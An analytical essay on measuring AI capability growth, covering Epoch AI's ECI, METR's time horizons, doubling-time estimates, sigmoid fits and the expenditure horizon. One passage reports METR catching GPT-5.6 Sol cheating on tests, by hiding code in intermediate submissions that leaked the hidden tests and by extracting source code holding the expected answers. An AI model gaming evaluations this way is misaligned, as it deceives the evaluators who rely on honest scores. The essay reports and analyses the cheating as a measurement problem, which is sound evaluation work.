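Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. The ECI's assumed S-curve determines the size of gains, and it treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88% on the same test. Other curves that fit the scores about as well would space the models differently. Even if the spacing were perfect, the scale would measure success at benchmark questions, which may not rise in proportion to the abilities people care about.

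This argument rules out some comparisons but not all. Suppose true capability is a smoothly stretched version of the ECI. Just before and just after a sudden change in pace, the best models are at almost the same point on the scale, so the stretching changes both slopes by the same factor. A sudden doubling of pace would therefore still be a doubling on any smoothly stretched scale.

Comparisons between distant parts of the scale, such as the gains of 2023 and those of 2026, don't have this protection. The April 2024 break is only partly protected, because estimating a slope takes a year or more of new models, and the frontier moves several points up the scale in that time.

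### Benchmarks that depend on the models

The protection fails completely if the scale has a sharp bend where newer tests replace older ones. People write benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and Epoch AI prefers unsaturated ones. Around 2024, many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared, at about the same time as models trained for such work. The newer tests also have steeper slopes, about 1.5 times as steep on average by one critic's estimate. Part of the apparent acceleration could then come from a change in how the scale measures ability.

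The formula allows some tests to be steeper than others, but it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. The models that connect old tests to new ones often score near the ceiling of the old and the floor of the new, where a small departure from that shape has large effects. Suppose the easy test in the worked example marks correct answers wrong on 2% of its questions. Models A and B would then score about 93% and 97%, and the method would put them 1 unit apart instead of 2. It would therefore estimate the hard test's slope at twice its true value and halve all later progress measured on that test. This would hide an acceleration, though other faults could make one appear where there was none. The real index has dozens of overlapping tests, which should reduce the effect of any single error but would not remove one that the older tests share.

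A change in the mix of skills could also change the slope of the trend. If maths ability rises by 2 units a year and writing ability by 1, an index that weights them equally rises by 1.5. If new tests shift the weights to 80% maths, the index rises by 1.8, which is 20% faster, although neither skill has sped up. At these rates, a 90% acceleration would require the index to switch almost entirely from writing to maths. A shift in the mix therefore probably explains only part of the 2024 break, unless the skills were improving at very different rates.

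Epoch AI has also looked for the break in other measures, and reports a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent. Epoch AI's maths index, for example, also combines tests of very different difficulty and could have the same fault. A more direct check would be to refit the ECI without the reasoning tests introduced since 2024 and see how much of the break remains.

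### One number for uneven skills

A single score works as a summary only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and mostly they do. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' predictions account for 81% of the variation in scores. The exceptions follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, and several do worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. In an analysis the paper cites, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension in much the same data. He named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths.

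A specialised model can therefore have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field, so Epoch AI also publishes scores for separate domains. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well on maths tests as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI scales every domain to the general index, so the domain scores can't show whether AI as a whole is better at maths than at coding.

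According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general ECI barely covered cybersecurity, and Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a score for it. A sudden gain in AI hacking skill therefore probably wouldn't show up in the general ECI.

### Few informative tests for the newest models

Epoch AI's *Overview* page lists 41 benchmarks, but only those that are neither too hard nor too easy for the best models help measure those models. Difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are also unreliable. Ho and colleagues expect their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones, because most models still score near zero on them. A model that does well on such a benchmark may be rated too highly until other models catch up and the difficulty estimate falls.

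Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions but takes other scores from outside leaderboards and from developers, who may publish only their best results. The tests it doesn't run often use different harnesses for different models. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

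Picking the top score makes these errors worse. On 1 September 2026, four models had scores between 161.1 and 162.5, each with an uncertainty range about six points wide. The top scorer in such a close group is likely to lead partly by luck, so the top score probably overstates the best model's ability a little.

### Claims the index can support

The ECI is good evidence for ranking models that are several points apart. For example, even the bottom of Claude Fable 5's range is nine points above GPT-5. But the ECI can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 Pro, which is less than one point behind.

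The index can also support a claim that progress changed pace sharply, if the comparison uses one edition of the index and the change is large relative to the uncertainty at both ends. The 2024 acceleration in the index meets that standard. The case that AI capability itself sped up is reasonable but weaker, because the new tests arrived at the same time, and estimates of the exact speedup factor are unreliable.

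The index can't show how many times more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI scale and 46% higher on the paper's scale, and both percentages depend on where each scale has its zero. A steady rise in the ECI also doesn't imply a steady rise in other measures. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

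## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

An ECI score means little except in comparison with other ECI scores. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, instead measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

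A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results. A model with a two-hour horizon will fail some tasks that take people ten minutes and complete some that take them a whole day. The horizon is therefore not the longest task that a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way.

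### From human times to a trend line

No single test was both easy enough to measure GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025, so Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts, the easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench has machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third set, HCAST, is a broader collection of software tasks. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

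METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

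Next, METR connects a model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens to finish. METR then fits an S-curve like the one behind the ECI, with task length as the measure of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂H − log₂t)))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes people, H is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. Because the logarithms are base 2, β measures how much each doubling of task length affects the model's chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length, shorter than H, at which the curve passes through 80%.

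Unlike the ECI, this method bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, so a new model's results don't change the difficulty of old tasks. It still assumes that going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from eight hours to sixteen.

Finally, METR plots the best models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. A straight line means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Some critics fit a curve that levels off, but METR doesn't. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

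### The gap between 50% and 80%

On the original set of tasks, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 10.7 times as long, a difference of 3.4 doublings. Over that range, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. This corresponds to a slope of about 0.4 in natural log-odds per doubling.

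| Time the task takes people | Chance of success implied by the slope |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours | 31% |
| 39 hours | 23% |

The top row is calculated from the formula, not measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

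The curve is shallow because the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. If length alone decided whether a model succeeded, its chance of success would drop from 100% to 0% at a single task length. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

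A shallow slope also makes the horizon estimate imprecise. With a slope of 0.4, the chance of success near the middle of the curve changes by only 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. If a model's success rate on tasks near its horizon is 10 points too high by luck, its estimated horizon is about twice what it should be. With a slope of 1, the same error would raise the estimate by only about a third. On 31 independent tasks that a model has an even chance of solving, the standard error of its success rate is 9 points, nearly enough to double or halve the estimated horizon. METR needs more tasks to make the estimate more precise. Running the model again on the same ones helps only a little, because on many of them it gets the same result every time.

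By the same arithmetic, if one model has twice the horizon of another and both have this slope, the better one succeeds 60% of the time on tasks where the other succeeds 50%. People who use both for work of that length might not notice the difference for a while. Three doublings a year would add 1.2 units of ability on the log-odds scale, slightly less than the 1.5 in the earlier hypothetical.

Progress can also look different at the two success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports from METR's results that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original tasks. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the record 50% horizon more than doubled, but Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only two minutes longer than GPT-5's. Anyone who needs dependable results would therefore have seen almost no progress in those three months. However,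 this comparison covers only two models, whose estimates have wide error bars, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the long run.

### The doubling time depends on the window

METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The total rose from 170 to 228, with 73 tasks added and 15 removed, and another 53 were changed. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last column of the table has rounded values from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), published a month later.

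| Model | Release | Original tasks, before the correction | Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 3 hours |
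| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 hours |

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts. All the figures in the next table predate the correction, and METR used older estimates for the earliest years in the first row.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
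|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

These rates soon lead to very different forecasts. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they give horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours for early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The long window includes years when AI developers worked differently, but a short window has few models, so each one affects the estimate more. METR published 95% intervals for the windows that start in 2019 and 2023 on the original tasks, and the interval for the 2023 window is 129 to 211 days. It gave no interval for either estimate that starts in 2024.

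The March correction affects the growth rate less than the window does, because a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling. The choice of tasks matters more. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On Time Horizon 1.1, it was 59 times as long, because GPT-4's estimate fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The implied doubling time between the two models drops from about 159 days to 109.

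METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but comparing the old and new software on the same tasks showed that this explains little of the difference. Two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

### Running out of long tasks

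To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the error range from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

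The improvement didn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's range for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top of the range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee points out that the apparent acceleration from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 could therefore be a statistical accident.

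In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test had reached its ceiling, so the figure is a lower bound and doesn't show how much longer the model's horizon might be. A forecaster who plotted 16 hours as an ordinary data point would see growth of only a third since Opus 4.6, and might conclude that progress had slowed.

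In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that the tasks had run out. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80%, and more at 95%. He is right about 80%. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons were proportionally as large for Mythos as for Opus 4.5, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, and METR has many more tasks of that length than of 16 hours. At 95%, however, even a small share of tasks that reject correct answers would be a serious problem.

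Measuring how long people take to complete longer tasks is also expensive. Having two specialists complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, about a year and a half for one person working full time.

Cheating creates a separate problem, which longer tasks wouldn't solve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that its horizon estimate for Sol depends heavily on how it detects and treats these attempts.

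A hypothetical model shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats successfully in 20% and fails in 40%. Its slope is 0.4.

| How METR might count the cheating runs | Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | about 4 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 8 hours |
| As successes | 60% | about 16 hours |

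None of these choices is clearly correct. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and Cursor's test of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that this is often false. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't. METR thinks that the wording of the harness's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

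### Criticism of the tasks and the timings

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, argues that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He says many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic, and he takes much of his evidence from Kwa and colleagues, who list ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake.

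METR accepts most of this. On its tracker page, it describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

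Witkin's objection is therefore strong against treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work in a real job, but weaker against the trend. Even if horizons on clean tasks are far longer than horizons on messy work, the two could grow at the same rate. Measuring horizons on real company work can help test whether they do.

He also accuses METR of relying on a very small and biased sample of its own peers for the human times, and of being less open about this than about the tasks. METR says that most of these people attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which is evidence that they are competent but not that they are typical. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has replied to methodological critics and maintains that the central findings hold.

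The effect of errors in the human times depends on the kind of error. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Random errors on single tasks would partly cancel out across the set. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and there are reasons to expect one. METR says its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. Learning an unfamiliar project may add more time to a long task than to a short one.

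Suppose the task times are right for one-minute tasks but four times too long for 16-hour tasks, and the error grows steadily in between. The measured range from one minute to 16 hours is about 10 doublings, but the true range is about eight, so a measured doubling time of four months would really be five months. If the whole error arose between one hour and 16 hours, that range would contain two doublings instead of four, and the doubling time within it would be eight months.

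METR averages only the successful times, which could cause an error in the other direction. People who gave up might have needed much longer, so leaving them out could make hard tasks look shorter than they are. The two errors may partly cancel, but with only 5 of the 31 tasks timed, nobody can tell by how much. Witkin's complaint about the sample is therefore most serious at the long end of the scale, where the newest models are.

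### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks and to some of the complaints about realism. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones.

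The length of tasks that AI models can complete has continued to grow for tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. Faisal says this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days), which is between METR's January estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023.

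If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is closer to the 49 hours that the 89-day trend predicts for September than to the 24 hours that the 131-day trend predicts. The comparison is fragile because METR changed the tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If those estimates were double the true times, Astra's horizon would be 20 hours and the slower trend would fit better. The new result is good evidence that the best models' horizons are well above the old 16-hour limit, but it doesn't establish which doubling time is right.

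Results on the open-ended tasks were less encouraging. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had started using tasks like these before the update. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a set of rated conceptual arguments and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

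Models had improved at designing evaluations, even though none of their designs was good enough to use. According to Faisal, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, and it now rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar is presumably lower than METR's standard for using a design. A count of usable designs would have stayed at zero all year, like scores on a benchmark that is still too hard.

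These ratings show order but not the size of the differences, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR also has only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such work is much harder to study and "especially to quantify". For now, the evidence for fast exponential growth comes from tasks that a computer can check. There is some evidence of improvement on tasks that need judgment, but no reliable measure of its speed.

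## When measures give different rates of progress

METR's checkable and open-ended tasks give different impressions of the same models. Two measures diverge when they imply different speeds, or opposite directions, for the same models over the same period. If the periods differ, the measures may not disagree. METR's time horizons, for example, have doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the more recent rate because it better covers the years when people have used frontier AI in research.

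### Skills, scales, success bars and budgets

The simplest reason measures diverge is that they test different skills. If a developer puts most of its effort into coding, its models will probably improve faster on coding tests than on tests of chart reading, and both results can be accurate.

Measures can also use different scales. METR's S-curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty. Their model predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement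 than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed most of that flat stretch as their horizons grew from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 minutes (o1). If Nguyen and Fithian are right, METR's chart makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look too fast compared with later progress. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the success rate required. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the record time horizon more than doubled at 50% success but barely changed at 80%.

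Differences in how testers divide a compute budget are easy to overlook, but they can change how models compare. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure work, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 equal GPU time on six tasks, either as one long run or as the best of several shorter ones. The long run won 9 of the 12 comparisons. Astra did better with it on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three. A tester who allowed only short runs would therefore rate Astra lower relative to Claude than one who allowed long runs, even with the same total GPU time.

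Growing budgets can also affect a trend over time. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if horizons and the cost of completing those tasks both triple every year, AI stays equally expensive relative to people. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive on price even as their horizons grow. A sensible rule from a METR research note (2026) is to use the raw score alone when extra spending hardly changes it, and to account for the budget when spending still brings high returns.

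### Four measures and eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared four measures to find out whether progress had sped up.

| Measure | What it covers | First cut-off date | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% horizon | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Maths index | Single questions from several maths tests | September 2024 | Yes |
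| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | No |

Because the METR series is logarithmic, acceleration there means that the doubling time has become shorter.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five could steepen continuously: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

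A flexible curve can fit past data closely by following its noise, then forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve on data not used to fit it. The researchers fitted the curves to all the data before an early cut-off date, predicted later results and recorded the errors, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

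On the three measures that accelerated, using separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. Epoch AI also compared the fits after removing single observations or blocks of 10% of the data. Several steepening curves did about as well as the two lines, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

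Uncertainty about whether progress is accelerating matters much more in a three-year forecast than in a six-month one. Suppose one curve gains 15 points every year, and another starts at the same pace but speeds up by 30% a year. After six months they are half a point apart, too small a gap for a benchmark to detect. After three years they are 23 points apart.

Epoch AI also chose its eight candidates in 2026, with hindsight that cross-validation doesn't correct for. Nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out. "Three out of four" also counts some of the evidence twice, since the ECI and the maths index both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock exam questions.

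### Why WeirdML V2 might be different

A single straight line fit WeirdML V2 best. Epoch AI offers three possible explanations for the difference, some better than others.

The measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks without checkable answers. That warning is reasonable for tasks outside the study, but it can't explain why WeirdML V2 gave a different result, because a computer scores its programming tasks too.

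Epoch AI suggests, more specifically, that the test's restrictions explain the lack of acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The lack of tools probably isn't the full explanation, since maths tests often exclude them too and maths progress still accelerated. The limit on attempts is a more plausible cause. Testers could check by running old and new models with 5, 20 and 50 attempts, with and without tools. An acceleration that appeared as the restrictions loosened would be good evidence for this explanation. Epoch AI's report doesn't include that comparison.

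Low statistical power alone may explain why WeirdML V2 shows no clear acceleration, since it has only about one year of results from before reasoning models. Suppose a new model comes out every quarter, random error moves each score by about 3 points, and progress speeds up from 8 points a year to 15. With five models before the change and six after it, the difference between the two slopes is about 1.5 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. With nine models before the change, spread over two years, the difference would be about 2.1 times its standard error.

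The first cut-off for WeirdML V2 was also January 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared. Every training set could therefore include models from before and after their arrival, and the cross-validation never tested a forecast made before it. The result mainly means that nobody has detected a change in the rate of progress on this kind of task, and it is weak evidence that the rate stayed steady.

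### An S-curve through METR's data

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, which does. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau in the near future was plausible, but accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible too.

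The average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is biased towards the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, while METR fits their logarithms. On the raw scale, a 20% error for GPT-5, at 138 minutes, adds 30 times as much to the squared error as a 100% error for GPT-4, at 5 minutes, so the last few models largely determine the shape of the curve. The sigmoid also has one more adjustable parameter, and both errors were measured on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

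The deeper difficulty is that early data can't fix the ceiling of a sigmoid. Its formula is

horizon = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the inflection and k the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the exp term is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is close to L × exp(−kt₀) × exp(kt). The data then reveal k and the product L × exp(−kt₀), but not L or t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

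In the table, all three curves start with a doubling time of four months.

| Months from the first curve's inflection | Ceiling of 10 hours | Ceiling of 20 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 35 min | 36 min | 38 min |
| −8 | 2.0 h | 2.2 h | 2.5 h |
| 0 | 5.0 h | 6.7 h | 10 h |
| +8 | 8.0 h | 13 h | 40 h |
| +16 | 9.4 h | 18 h | 160 h |

Even at the first curve's inflection point, the two sigmoids differ by only a third, and METR's error range for a single recent model can be far wider than that. The ceiling becomes clear only after growth has visibly slowed, when a forecaster has little need for the formula.

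The paper gives no value for its ceiling, but a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. To fit well, the curve has to pass near o3's 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's 138 minutes in August. Its value at the June inflection was therefore probably between the two, which puts the ceiling at roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the dataset, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, above the estimated ceiling. The podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) mentioned that result a month before the paper's preprint date.

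METR measured the next models on its newer tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by about 30%. For a fair comparison, the ceiling should therefore rise to perhaps 4 to 6 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's estimated horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for that estimate, so even the low end is above the adjusted ceiling.

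GPT-5.6 Sol's result is less useful as evidence because the model cheated on some runs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. When cheating counts as failure, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and overlaps the ceiling of the simple sigmoid that bends in June 2025. The Mythos result is enough on its own to reject that sigmoid.

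Ge and colleagues also have a more complex model, which is harder to reject. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The base part bends in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. The combined projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a reported horizon of about a working week. That estimate is uncertain, but it does not look like a plateau.

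The paper's more general argument still holds, because it predicts a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough. Several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential for years if a new one starts as the old ones flatten. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for evenly spaced sigmoids. In that simplified version, the percentage growth rate can only fall, since every component slows in percentage terms from the start. Epoch AI finds that the growth rate of METR's horizons rose instead. The fitted version can accelerate when the reasoning boost begins, so it can accommodate that finding. The argument gives a reason to expect a slowdown if new methods stop arriving, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

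### Progress per dollar

In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that makes AI agents look much weaker than time horizons do. It is the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement on a problem, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Agents usually make quick gains and then run out of the kinds of improvement they can find, so running one twice doesn't double the gain.

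METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

To estimate the labor cost of progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six records. The contributors recalled spending around 140 hours on a combined improvement of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge then estimated the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion. METR raised these estimates by 58% to match what the contributors remembered, which gave about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost roughly $2,500.

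Six AI models then worked alone on record 78, from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for the model and its computing time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR rechecked their solutions and found none, so their horizons are zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speed-up.

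The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, and these accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he singled out GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loader for praise.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
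|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models at the low end. The expenditure horizon is therefore a poor basis for a growth rate, at least until METR has better data on human costs.

The conflict with time horizons is also smaller than it looks. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, the same order of magnitude as Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The conversion is rough because experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. Opus 4.8's result looks tiny mainly when compared with the whole project, which METR estimates took people 1,650 hours, or about $250,000.

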